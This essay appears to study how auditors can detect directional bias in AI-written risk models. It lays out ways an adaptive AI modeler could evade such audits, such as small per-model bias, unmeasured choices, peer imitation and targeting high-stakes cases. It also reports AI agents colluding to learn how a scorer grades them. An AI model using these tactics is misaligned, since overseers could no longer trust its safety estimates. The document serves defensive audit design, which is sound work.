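# How a modeler can evade a statistical audit, and which audit designs hold up

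## What is audited, and what the modeler knows

A statistical audit of modeling choices checks whether someone who builds many quantitative models has favored one conclusion. The rules for building a risk model leave some choices to the modeler, such as how many years of data to use, which probability distribution to fit, whether two failures can share a cause, and what to leave out. Competent modelers make these choices differently. A modeler who keeps choosing the option that makes a system look safer has a directional bias, even if an expert could defend each choice on its own. The audit looks for this bias across many models because it rarely shows in one.

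Here the modeler is an AI system that builds models, and the auditor is whoever tests those models for directional bias and can act on the result. Such an audit is fairly easy to design when the modeler has no information about it, but difficult when the modeler has some and its choices depend on that information.

### Why a proof of safety depends on the model behind it

Much of the reason to audit an AI's modeling choices comes from a proposal to give AI systems mathematical guarantees of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or at least bounds the probability of harm, relative to the world model.

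A proven bound on the failure rate holds relative to an assumption about how failures depend on each other. Suppose a machine has two redundant components, each of which fails at most once in 1,000 runs. If the failures are independent, both components fail together at most once in a million runs. If one percent of failures come from a cause that hits both, such as a shared power supply, the bound is about eleven in a million. If the components always fail together, it is one in a thousand. A verifier can correctly prove each of these bounds from its assumption, but somebody has to choose the assumption for the real machine, and reasonable engineers could easily disagree over whether the shared cause accounts for one percent of failures or none.

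Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this by carrying uncertainty about the model through the proof. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, then the system should meet its specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Over 1,000 steps, this bound is about 90 percent if ε is one in 10,000, and about 37 percent if ε is one in 1,000. The method works well when the modeler is honest about the uncertainty. But ε is also a modeling choice, and the person who chooses it may be the one who wrote the rest of the model.

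The modeler may well be an AI. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that engineers can write accurate enough models by hand for systems as complex as an economy or an ecosystem, and one of their suggestions is to have large language models write them as probabilistic programs (code that describes a random process). They rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would provide, and they put these AI-written programs at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly someone audits them. Level 3 requires a full audit by human experts in the domain. They also say the framework helps regulators by making developers state their assumptions, which regulators can then challenge. This works much better when a single assumption looks wrong than when a hundred assumptions each look fine but mostly bias the model in the same direction.

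Work on the framework has since shifted towards tools for verification. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme that grew out of the same ideas, with a budget of £59m according to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In November 2025 the programme dropped a planned strand on specialized AI systems. Dalrymple, then its director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected many of the needed capabilities to arrive by default in general frontier models. The revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18m from machine learning to the verification tools and concedes that international agreement on requiring such proofs before deployment has become less likely. The programme will be applied first to cybersecurity, and it lists epidemiology, climate prediction and risk assessment as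 other possible domains. It ends in late 2027. Elsewhere the idea is still partly an aspiration. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes, as a vision, that agents should learn world models that can be formally analysed.

Ammann writes in the thesis that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans have to audit with care. Better software speeds up proof checking, but a deep review, meaning a full independent rebuild of a risk model, still takes expert time. An auditor who receives a few models a year can rebuild them all, but one who receives hundreds has to rebuild a few and rely on statistics for the rest.

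### Falsified data, honest error and permissible choices

A risk model can be too optimistic because its author invented data or reported a number that the code does not produce. An auditor with the data and the code can detect such falsification from that model alone, by rerunning the analysis and finding the mismatch.

Honest errors, unlike deliberate manipulation, should roughly balance over many models. A competent modeler may fit a distribution with tails that are too thin, or miss a failure mode, and on another occasion err towards caution. Such errors can still do harm. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimization can favor actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically, so a planner may find and use the errors that make its plans look better than they are. The survey treats failures without an attacker separately from deliberate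 manipulation, because attributing a failure depends on telling these causes apart. The remedy for honest error is a better model, and a test for the direction of errors adds little.

Biased but permissible choices fall between the two. Nothing in the model is false, but the errors do not cancel out. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which an interested party exploits the fact that many prediction models are about equally accurate. In "hard manipulation", the party directly edits the parameters of a fitted model. In "soft manipulation", it fits many plausible models, all within a small tolerance of the best accuracy, and reports the one whose output it prefers.

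Chou and colleagues compare what auditors can catch with different levels of access. An auditor who sees only documentation and outputs misses both hard and soft manipulation, and so does one who can also query the model. An auditor with access to the training data and code can detect hard manipulation by finding the original, unedited model, but still misses soft manipulation. Refitting the chosen model from the disclosed code and data gives exactly the same model, because the disclosed procedure did produce it. The disclosure has no record of the models that the developer fitted and discarded. In their scheme, only a search plan registered in advance closes this gap. They assume that developers avoid outright lies for fear of severe penalties, which is also a reasonable starting assumption for a modeler under audit.

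A modeler can introduce this kind of bias without intending to. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) follows a team that works with an AI assistant to estimate how an annual billing offer changes the cost of winning a customer. The first analysis finds a 4.2 percent reduction that is not statistically significant. The analyst later shortens the measuring window from twelve months to six, and has an argument for doing so. By the end, the team has tried four specifications and kept the most favorable. In a parallel example, the analyst sincerely believes each step is a legitimate refinement. The assistant creates no record of the abandoned versions unless someone deliberately builds one, whereas in older forms of specification search, leaving no trail took effort.

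If four defensible results scatter independently around the truth, the most favorable one is on average about one standard deviation from the truth in the modeler's favor. Real specifications share data and assumptions, so the gain from picking the most favorable result is usually smaller, but it recurs with every model.

Directional bias can arise with or without a motive, so no test on results alone can establish a motive. An auditor can still check whether the bias moves when they start to measure something new. Bias that comes from habit should stay where it is. If it moves to where the new measurement doesn't cover it, the modeler's choices probably depend on the audit.

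### Why many models can reveal what one cannot

The running example is an AI modeler under audit for a year, with these numbers:

- The modeler writes 400 risk models.
- Each model has a reference estimate, an independent result for the same question.
- The honest spread is 1. This is the standard deviation of results among competent modelers with no preferred conclusion, and it serves as the unit for measuring bias.
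- Honest errors are independent from one model to the next.
- The auditor has a list of 20 modeling choices that each model must settle.
- In 40 of the models the stake is high, meaning that serious harm follows if the model wrongly shows a system to be safe.
- The auditor can afford 20 deep reviews.

For each model, the auditor computes a deviation, which is the modeler's result minus the reference estimate, signed so that positive values make the system look safer. The practical effect of a bias depends on the field. If one honest spread corresponds to a factor of three in an estimated failure probability, a bias of 0.2 spreads lowers that estimate by about a fifth. An expert reading the model would have no reason to object to the lower estimate.

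Two of the assumptions favor the auditor. The example treats the reference estimates as exact. If each came from a single honest modeler, the deviations would have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the auditor would need twice as many models to detect the same bias equally well. The example also treats the deviations as independent, but one AI system writes all 400 models and could repeat the same innocent mistake in many of them.

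A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is nothing to find. Here, that means the modeler's deviations average zero apart from chance. The auditor sets a threshold that an honest modeler would rarely cross. The probability that one does is the false-positive rate, commonly set at 5 percent. For one deviation with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 1, that rate puts the threshold at about 1.64. Power is the probability that the test flags a bias of a given size.

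If the modeler shifts every result by 0.2, the test, applied to one model, flags the modeler about 7 percent of the time, hardly more than the 5 percent at which it flags an honest one. A reviewer who reads the model closely may not do much better. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) found in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that AI analysts with the same data and the same question can reach opposite conclusions through defensible analyses, and the reviewer sees only the analysis the modeler chose.

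Running the same test separately on each of the 400 models makes poor use of the data. An honest modeler would trigger about 20 flags a year by chance, and the biased one about 30. Chance alone could therefore use up all 20 deep reviews. An expert who rebuilt the flagged models would find the choices in them just as defensible as those in the models that passed.

A pooled test, which uses the average deviation over many models, is far better at detecting bias. Averaging partly cancels independent errors but leaves a constant bias unchanged. The standard error measures how much an average varies by chance. For independent deviations, it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of models, so it is 0.1 for 100 models and 0.05 for 400. A bias of 0.2 is a fifth of the standard deviation of one result, but four standard errors of the yearly average over 400 models.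 At the same false-positive rate of 5 percent, the pooled test flags this bias about 99 percent of the time.

A flag indicates only that the modeler's estimates differ systematically from the reference estimates. The reference estimates could be at fault if whoever produced them is habitually cautious. Wang and colleagues make the related point that when a model evaluates another system, the evaluation's value as evidence depends on how independent the model is of that system. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence when statistical power is low, as it always is for one model and a small bias.

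### What the modeler knows about the audit

The 99 percent figure assumes that the modeler behaves the same way whatever the auditor measures, but an adaptive modeler might behave differently. We say the modeler "knows" something about the audit when that information is present in its training data, instructions or working context and affects its choices.

At a minimum, a modeler can know that audits exist. It is probably impossible to keep this from an AI system, since regulations and papers on audit methods are public and likely to appear in its training data. A modeler that knows only this has a reason to reduce its bias but doesn't know where the bias would escape notice. The auditor would see smaller deviations throughout, and could still treat the measured models and choices as representative of the rest.

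A modeler who also knows the tests knows which statistics the auditor computes, where the thresholds lie, and which of the 20 choices are benchmarked dimensions, meaning choices or outputs that the auditor measures and compares. In the running example, the pooled test raises a flag when the average deviation exceeds about 0.08. If the modeler knows that figure, an average of 0.07 is harder to interpret, because it could come from a somewhat unlucky honest modeler or from one who deliberately stayed just under the threshold. Chou and colleagues cite work on a similar weakness in audits of prediction models, where a developer who can anticipate which outcomes an auditor will find plausible can choose a model that passes the audit and deploy a different one.

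A modeler may also know which cases the auditor will check. Random sampling supports conclusions about unchecked models only because the checked ones resemble them, and a modeler that can recognize the checked cases can make them differ from the rest. Twenty clean deep reviews would then show that those 20 models are clean but reveal very little about the other 380. Yan and Zhang, whose work Chou and colleagues discuss, define manipulation-proof auditing to account for this. Their definition allows a firm to switch after the audit to any model in its model class that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries. To withstand such a switch, the auditor has to choose queries whose answers also constrain how the model can behave on unchecked cases.

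Finally, the modeler may see earlier results. Each pass or fail reveals something about the tests, even if nobody has disclosed them. Bertran and colleagues mention a result from the theory of adaptive data analysis that repeated interaction with a dataset can lead an analyst to fit its chance patterns, even though no single step looks unsound. Something similar should happen when the modeler interacts repeatedly with an audit. This feedback is hard to avoid, because a developer has to know that a model was flagged in order to correct it. If the developer also trains the modeler on audit outcomes, the training will tend to favor whatever passes, whether or not the modeler ever reasons about the audit.

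These degrees of knowledge can occur in any combination. A modeler might have years of results and no description of the tests, or a complete description and no feedback. A designer should not assume that the modeler has only the information someone chose to give it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the July incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. It found that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had worked together to learn how an automated scorer graded them, and had wrongly concluded that the scorer would check how they obtained their answers.

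An adaptive modeler has four main ways to evade a statistical audit. It can keep the bias small in every model, so that each deviation looks ordinary and only a pooled test has a real chance of detecting the bias. It can put the bias in choices or outputs that the auditor does not benchmark, so that the measured quantities look the same as an honest modeler's. It can imitate its peers, so that its results fall inside the peer distribution, the range that other modelers produce for the same question. Comparing its results with that range then reveals nothing, even if the peers share the bias. Finally, it can save its bias for the 40 models with high stakes, which shifts the average over all 400 by only a tenth of the bias in those 40.

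## Measuring how far permissible choices can move a result

Before calling a deviation suspicious, an auditor needs to know how much a result can vary within the rules. This requires measuring both the honest spread, which is how much results vary when modelers aren't seeking a particular answer, and the reachable range, which is how far a modeler could move the result by searching through defensible models and keeping a favorable one. The reachable range is usually much wider, and it grows with the amount of searching.

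### Models that fit about equally well

Machine-learning researchers can describe this room precisely for prediction models. They fit many models, find the one with the smallest error on data held back from training, and collect all the models that do nearly as well. A model f belongs to the collection when L(f) ≤ (1 + t)L\*, where L(f) is the model's error, L\* is the error of the best model, and t is a tolerance the researcher picks. The collection is called the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Its members predict about equally well overall, but they can disagree about any particular case.

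Chou and colleagues measured what a party can achieve by selecting a fitted model from such a set without editing it. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded 0 or 1). If the best model scores 0.200, a tolerance of 1 percent admits every model that scores 0.202 or less.

They used four public datasets common in fairness research. For each one, they first simulated a good-faith analyst, who tries a little over 600 ordinary candidates and keeps the best-scoring one. They then built a pool of about 2,400 to 2,800 fitted models, which differed in data cleaning, model type, settings and random seed, and scored most of them under four calibration methods. Finally, they counted the people for whom at least one near-equal model in the pool reversed the good-faith analyst's decision.

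| Dataset and prediction | Tolerance 0.1% | Tolerance 1% | Tolerance 1%, several metrics | Tolerance 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC: repaying a home-equity credit line | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS: rearrest within two years | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
| Adult: income above $50,000 | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German credit: good or bad credit risk | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

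In the column for several metrics, the audit also checks how well the model ranks people, how well calibrated it is, and whether it treats a protected group significantly worse than the good-faith model does. These checks reduce the share of reversible decisions by roughly a quarter to two fifths.

The differences between datasets matter more to an auditor than any single figure. On the German data, only 26 near-equal models could reverse almost half of the decisions. That dataset has 1,000 people, and the models were scored on 200 of them, so a 1 percent difference in Brier score is probably noise. On the Adult data, with almost 49,000 people, 90 near-equal models could reverse fewer than one decision in twenty. So an auditor can't use a figure from another field for how far permissible choices can move a result, and should expect them to move it further where data are scarce, as they usually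 are for rare failures.

The table also counts each person separately, and the model that reverses the decision may differ from person to person. A lender that must apply one model to every applicant could not reverse all of these decisions together. The modeler in the running example is less constrained, because it writes a separate model for each of its 400 questions.

### When the question is about something nobody has observed

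Chou and colleagues also tested an estimate of how much climate change has increased the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California. This estimate resembles a safety model more than a credit decision does, because it concerns conditions that nobody has observed.

The data cover 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020. On 380 of them, or 2.1 percent, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. The analyst fits a model to these data to estimate how weather and terrain affect growth. The analyst then changes each day's temperature and dryness to pre-industrial values and uses the model to estimate how likely extreme growth would have been. The result is the fraction of attributable risk, which is 1 minus the pre-industrial probability divided by the present-day one. A value of zero means climate change made no difference.

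The good-faith model gave 0.32. Among models within 1 percent of its Brier score, the estimate ranged from −0.11 to 0.48. The underlying estimated probability of extreme growth on a fire day in a pre-industrial climate ranged from 1.1 to 2.4 percent across these models. When the models also had to pass the additional metrics, the range of the estimate narrowed to between 0.01 and 0.32.

All of these models had nearly the same accuracy on the weather that occurred. Accuracy checks constrain a model only where there are outcomes to check against, and there are none for the pre-industrial climate. There are also none for an AI system in a situation it hasn't yet encountered. A test of predictive accuracy could therefore pass several safety models whose estimates of the system's failure probability in that situation differ by a factor of two.

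The good-faith model sits at the upper end of the narrower range, so every other model that passed the checks gave the same or a smaller effect of climate change. If an auditor used the best-scoring model as the reference, honest modelers who chose other acceptable models could all deviate in the same direction, and a pooled test might flag them. The ends of a range don't show where most honest results would fall, so this might not happen in practice, but the risk is a good reason to take the reference estimate from several independent modelers rather than from the best-scoring model.

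Model selection also affects estimates for single cases more than the total. With the additional metrics, no model that passed the checks reversed the sign of the overall estimate, but on 72 percent of the 380 extreme days, at least one reversed the sign for that day. Without those metrics, the share was 89 percent. Chou and colleagues note that climate lawsuits usually concern one event, so a party to such a case could often still reverse the estimate by choosing among models that pass.

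### What AI analysts do with a preference

Chou and colleagues deliberately searched for favorable models. An AI analyst might have a preference even if no one tells it to search for a result that fits. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) tested whether that preference alone is enough to move the result.

They chose four questions on which human researchers disagree: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each a short paragraph stating a belief, followed by an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. No persona included a request for a particular result. Twenty agents per persona then worked on the same data. Each agent fitted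 ten models per round for ten rounds, looking at the results before starting the next round, and then picked one of its 100 models to report.

The opposing personas reported systematically different results on all four questions. For the immigration question, Borjas and Breznau provide a human benchmark in their study of 42 research teams that had stated their views on immigration. On average, the estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of support for welfare for each percentage point of immigrants in the population. The AI personas differed by 0.020, or 72 percent of the human gap. The AI gap in statistical significance was nearly nine times the human gap. The agents evidently had more freedom over how certain a result looked than over the result itself. This matters for risk models because they also report uncertainty.

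Miao and colleagues tested whether the gap between personas depended on a real effect by shuffling the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any true link with welfare attitudes. The personas' results still differed by 0.008. Modeling choices alone can therefore produce a gap, though the real data probably gave the agents more patterns to work with.

Reviewers mostly failed to identify the biased work. An AI reviewer, using a different company's model from the analysts, found no major methodological errors in 137 of the 160 reported analyses (86 percent). Three people with doctoral-level statistical training also judged each analysis in a sample of 40, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78 percent). The AI reviewer passed analyses from opposing personas at about the same rate, so excluding those it failed did not remove the gap between the personas.

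The 86 percent pass rate applies to corrected work, because another agent had already checked the analyses and repaired their statistical inference where necessary. The human reviewers agreed only weakly with each other. Both kinds of reviewer were judging whether an analysis was defensible, and most of the analyses were. They saw a summary of the chosen model, about as detailed as a published paper would give, but not the 99 models that the agent had fitted and set aside.

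Because the agents logged every model, Miao and colleagues could trace where the bias entered. In the first round, agents with opposing personas got almost the same results. Their results then diverged further each round as they explored different kinds of models, and the gap widened again when each agent chose what to report. In one example, both sides saw nearly the same negative association between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while the pro-immigration agent suspected a confounding difference between countries and planned further adjustments. Many statisticians would approve of those adjustments, but making them only when the result is unwelcome introduces bias.

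With a neutral persona added, the agents produced 4,392 models on the immigration question that passed review, and 71 percent of these gave a negative estimate. The logs also show that the most important choice was how to measure immigration. Models that used the stock of immigrants living in a country tended strongly toward negative conclusions, while those that used the yearly flow tended toward positive ones. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents. A classifier given only a model's description predicted the sign of the model's estimate with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An analyst could therefore often tell which way a choice would push the estimate before running the model.

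### Why other experiments found a smaller effect

Bertran and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with 4,946 runs across three datasets, four language models and five personas. They asked whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news have policy positions that fit their ideology more closely. Two personas described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible. Two others prompted the analyst to look for supporting results, and the stronger of these openly encouraged it to try specifications until one supported the hypothesis.

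The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most skeptical persona and the one most strongly encouraged to search. Most of this difference came from the instruction to search. Analysts who read only that the hypothesis was plausible, or that it was implausible, reached fairly similar conclusions.

Review worked better here than it did for Miao and colleagues. An AI auditor excluded 21 to 23 percent of the runs by analysts who weren't told to search, but 53 and 57 percent of the runs by the two kinds who were. It could see the searching because it read the full transcript of each run, including intermediate results. Excluding these runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. The comparison is imperfect because analysts told to search also overstated their findings more often, which made them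 easier to catch. It still suggests that access to the modeler's working record helps an auditor much more than access to the finished model.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict Miao and colleagues directly. They used the same survey program and the same immigration question, with 20 runs of Claude Code and 20 of Codex in each condition. In one condition, the prompt opened by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it therefore favored tougher immigration laws. For both agents, the average estimate moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the planted belief. Human teams with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for neutral teams.

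Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the planted belief changed the agents' methods but not their estimates. Claude Code tended to include more countries, and Codex tended to add controls for fixed differences between countries and years. But none of these individual shifts was statistically detectable with 20 runs, so the evidence that the methods changed is weaker than the evidence that the estimates didn't.

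Several differences in design could explain why the two experiments disagree:

- **What they averaged.** Miao and colleagues compared the one model that each agent chose to report. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over all the models that a run produced, which removes any bias from the final selection.
- **When the agents committed to a method.** The agents in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues wrote a plan before they analyzed anything. Miao and colleagues had theirs revise the approach nine times after seeing results, and found almost no gap before the first revision.
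- **How strongly the prompt pressed the belief.** Miao and colleagues' agents read "Recall your perspective on this research question" at the start of every round. Their persona also encouraged them to trust their own judgment about which findings were credible.
- **What they compared.** Miao and colleagues set two opposing beliefs against each other. Alizadeh and colleagues set one belief against no stated belief, which would show only part of the same gap.
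- **Which models they used.** Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models (Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, against Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4), which may be harder to influence in this way.

Neither experiment varies these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Most plausibly, a belief does little in a single planned analysis and much more when the analyst repeatedly sees results and then reports only one. This fits the near-zero gap in Miao and colleagues' first round and the modest effect of belief alone in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, where analysts did not have to work through 100 models. The averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Miao and colleagues found a gap among all the models of the later rounds, before any agent had selected one.

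The 72 percent figure makes the human benchmark look more solid than it is. Bertran and colleagues point out that the original studies of many human analysts, including the one behind the immigration data, found no strong link between researchers' prior beliefs and their results. The link comes from a later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau.

The setup of Miao and colleagues is probably more relevant to an audit of risk models, because a modeler submits one model per question and can look at results along the way. To get closer to the conditions of Alizadeh and colleagues, an auditor would have to ask for all the models the modeler ran and average over them.

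Alizadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect in another condition, where they told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates again changed little, with the share of significantly negative ones rising from 18.7 to 26.0 percent, but the number of runs whose written conclusions declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20. An audit of estimates alone would miss this change. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

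Their explanation is that Claude Code stopped committing to a rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Twelve of its 20 plans under this instruction had no such rule, and at least ten of those twelve runs declared support. But 18 of the 20 runs declared support, so at least six of the eight with a rule must have declared it too, and omitting the rule can't be the main cause. Whatever the cause, the step from a number to a statement such as "this system is safe" is also a modeling choice, and the auditor should fix it or measure it. The deviations in the running example would not reveal a bias in that step.

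### Banks that set their own capital requirements

These experiments show that permissible choices leave room to move a result, that current AI systems can use that room, and that a reviewer of the finished model often can't tell when they have. But in each experiment the researchers wrote the belief or the instruction into the prompt, so none shows an AI biasing its models unprompted and on purpose. Alizadeh and colleagues explicitly warn against reading their results as deception. Whether an AI modeler would bias a result for its own reasons is an open question.

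The best evidence about modelers who have a motive of their own, rather than one written into a prompt, comes from banks. Regulators require a bank to fund itself partly with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Riskier assets require more capital, and larger banks are allowed to measure that risk with their own models. Capital is expensive, so a bank gains when its models produce lower risk estimates.

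Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, collected data by hand on how banks calculate value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a trading portfolio should exceed only rarely. Reported risk varied systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of historical data, all of which the bank chooses. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks that used a less conservative simulation method reported lower risk to the regulator even though their actual market risk was higher, so a tendency for safer banks to choose simpler methods can't easily explain the pattern.

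*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) provides better evidence on cause, using German bank loans and the introduction of new capital rules in 2007. Under these rules, a bank's own estimate of a borrower's probability of default within a year could determine how much capital a loan required. The supervisor approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a large bank's estimates affected the capital requirement for only some of its loans.

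Behn and colleagues compared banks that lent to the same firm in the same year. Each bank estimated the firm's probability of default, but only some banks' capital requirements depended on the estimate. Those banks' estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower than the others'. For a typical borrower, a difference of that size reduces the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

If one honest spread is again a factor of three, an estimate for one loan that is 22 to 29 percent too low has a bias of only about 0.23 to 0.31 spreads, so a reviewer with a single loan file could hardly object. But Behn and colleagues calculate that replacing the reported probabilities with actual default rates would have raised the required capital for all the loans concerned by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

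Behn and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that the underestimation was an honest mistake, even though a financial crisis fell in the middle of the period. It appears in every year up to 2012, through both the downturn and the recovery. The banks charged at least as much interest on these loans as on comparable ones, which suggests that they knew the risk. The underestimation was also larger where banks had more to gain from it: for borrowers whose low default probabilities meant that each reduction saved more capital, for banks that were short of capital, and for banks whose business was mostly lending. It was larger, too, under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

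The banks underestimated defaults more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before it. The gap between actual and estimated default rates was about 0.8 percentage points larger for the newer loans in 2009 and 1 point larger in 2010. When an existing loan moved to the new rules, its estimated default probability did not change significantly, so an auditor who looked for revisions to existing estimates would have missed the problem.

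This pattern could also arise without anyone deciding to mislead. Behn and colleagues suggest that the reform changed what the banks' staff had reason to record. A loan officer who knows something unfavorable about a borrower, but can't document it, has less reason to enter it if doing so means the bank must hold more capital. The model then becomes less accurate without anyone altering it. Something similar could happen to an AI modeler whose developer rewards it for models that clients accept.

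### Putting a number on the room

The auditor in the running example has to measure one honest spread in real units. The most direct way is to give a sample of the 400 questions to independent modelers who have no preferred answer and calculate the standard deviation of their results. AI analysts have made this affordable. Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 for each run of roughly 100 models. At that price, 20 neutral runs for each of the 400 questions would cost about $13,400, although a serious risk model would take more work than a regression on survey data. Miao and colleagues use the same kind of collection of results to score how extreme a reported result is, and they call this score the m-value.

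Twenty results for a single question determine the standard deviation only to within about 16 percent. If the auditor can assume that 40 questions have a similar spread, pooling them reduces the uncertainty to about 3 percent.

A more serious worry is that AI analysts may differ from each other less than competent modelers in general do. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the choices in pairs of models on a similarity scale from 0 (no choices in common) to 1 (identical models). The median was 0.70 for pairs of models built by Codex and about 0.45 for pairs built by humans. Claude Code's models were as varied as the human ones by this measure, but its estimates for some outcomes were closer together than the human teams' estimates. Both agents also used a narrower selection of countries than the human teams did.

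If the auditor puts the honest spread at 0.7 when it is really 1, the pooled test will flag an honest modeler about 12 percent of the time instead of 5. Overestimating the spread does less damage in this example. If the auditor puts it at 1.4, the test over 400 models will still detect a bias of 0.2 about 96 percent of the time. An auditor who is unsure should therefore use the larger figure, at least while there are hundreds of models to pool. The auditor could avoid guessing by estimating the spread from the scatter of the modeler's own deviations, but the modeler would then have some control over the estimate.

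An auditor can estimate the reachable range from the same collection of neutral results. The most favorable of 100 independent results drawn from the honest distribution is on average 2.5 spreads from the center, and the most favorable of ten is 1.5 spreads away. As before, these distances are smaller when the models share data and assumptions. Still, the bias of 0.2 in the running example takes very little selection. Keeping the more favorable of two independent drafts gains 0.56 spreads on average, so doing this in about 140 of the 400 models would be enough.

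More detailed rules can sometimes narrow the range of results a modeler can reach. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw a good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the choices the team had left undocumented made little difference. But when Miao and colleagues fixed in advance exactly which quantity every agent had to estimate, the gap between personas stayed about the same, so the agents' remaining choices could still move the result about as far.

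## Testing for a small bias spread over many models

A modeler that selects only lightly among its drafts could keep its bias to 0.05 in every model, and no single result would look unusual. The auditor would then have to rely on the average deviation across models, and the smallest bias they could detect this way depends mostly on the number of models.

### The pooled test, step by step

Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the deviations of the N models, in units of the honest spread. An honest modeler's deviations average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. A modeler with a bias of d in every model has deviations that average d, with the same standard deviation. The auditor adds them up and divides by the square root of N:

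z = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / √N

The sum of N independent deviations has a standard deviation of √N, so dividing by √N brings it back to 1. For an honest modeler, z averages zero and exceeds 1.645 only 5 percent of the time, so the auditor raises a flag above that value. For a biased modeler the sum averages Nd, and z averages Nd/√N, or d√N. The power of the test is therefore

power = Φ(d√N − 1.645)

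where Φ(a) is the probability that a bell-shaped variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a. For 80 percent power, d√N has to exceed the threshold by 0.84, which makes it 2.49. The smallest bias that the test detects with 80 percent power is thus 2.49/√N.

With 400 models, that is 0.124. If one spread is a factor of three in the failure probability, a bias of 0.124 lowers each estimate by about 13 percent. A bias of 0.05 lowers each estimate by about 5 percent and moves z by only 1, so a test on one year of models detects the bias 26 percent of the time. Pooling ten years of models raises the detection rate to about 94 percent.

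| Years pooled | Models | Bias detected with 80% power | Total over all models at that bias | Power against a bias of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.124 | 50 spreads | 26% |
| 2 | 800 | 0.088 | 70 spreads | 41% |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.056 | 111 spreads | 72% |
| 10 | 4,000 | 0.039 | 157 spreads | 94% |

As the number of models N grows, the bias that can escape detection shrinks in each model (third column), but the total over all models grows with the square root of N (fourth column). Ten times as many models therefore allow about three times as much total bias. Pooling models across years still limits bias much better than starting afresh every year. Without pooling, the modeler could stay at the one-year level throughout, and the ten-year total would be about 500 spreads.

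If the deviations are independent and normally distributed and the bias is the same in every model, no other test of these deviations has more power at the same false-positive rate, so the auditor can do better only with better data. The smallest detectable bias is proportional to the honest spread, so halving that spread, for instance by fixing some modeling choices in the rules, improves detection as much as having four times as many models.

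### The square-root law

Engineers have found the same trade-off in hidden radio transmissions. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, consider a warden who listens to a channel and tries to tell a transmitter's signal from background noise. They prove that the transmitter can send on the order of √n bits in n uses of the channel while the warden does little better than guess. If it tries to send more, then as n grows, either the warden will almost certainly detect it or the receiver won't be able to decode the message reliably.

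Their proof uses the sum of the warden's two error rates, α for false alarms and β for missed transmissions. This sum is 1 for a warden who guesses. The more the observations differ with and without a signal, the further below 1 the best possible test can bring it. Bash and colleagues bound this difference using relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Relative entropy adds up over independent observations, so n observations give n times as much as one. For a weak signal, it grows with the square of the signal's strength. The transmitter can therefore offset four times as many observations by halving the strength.

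The same argument applies to the audit. Shifting one deviation by d produces a relative entropy of d²/2, so shifting N of them produces Nd²/2, and detectability depends only on d√N. With a bias of 0.05 in each of 400 models, the best possible test has a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β that sum to about 0.62, for example 31 percent each.

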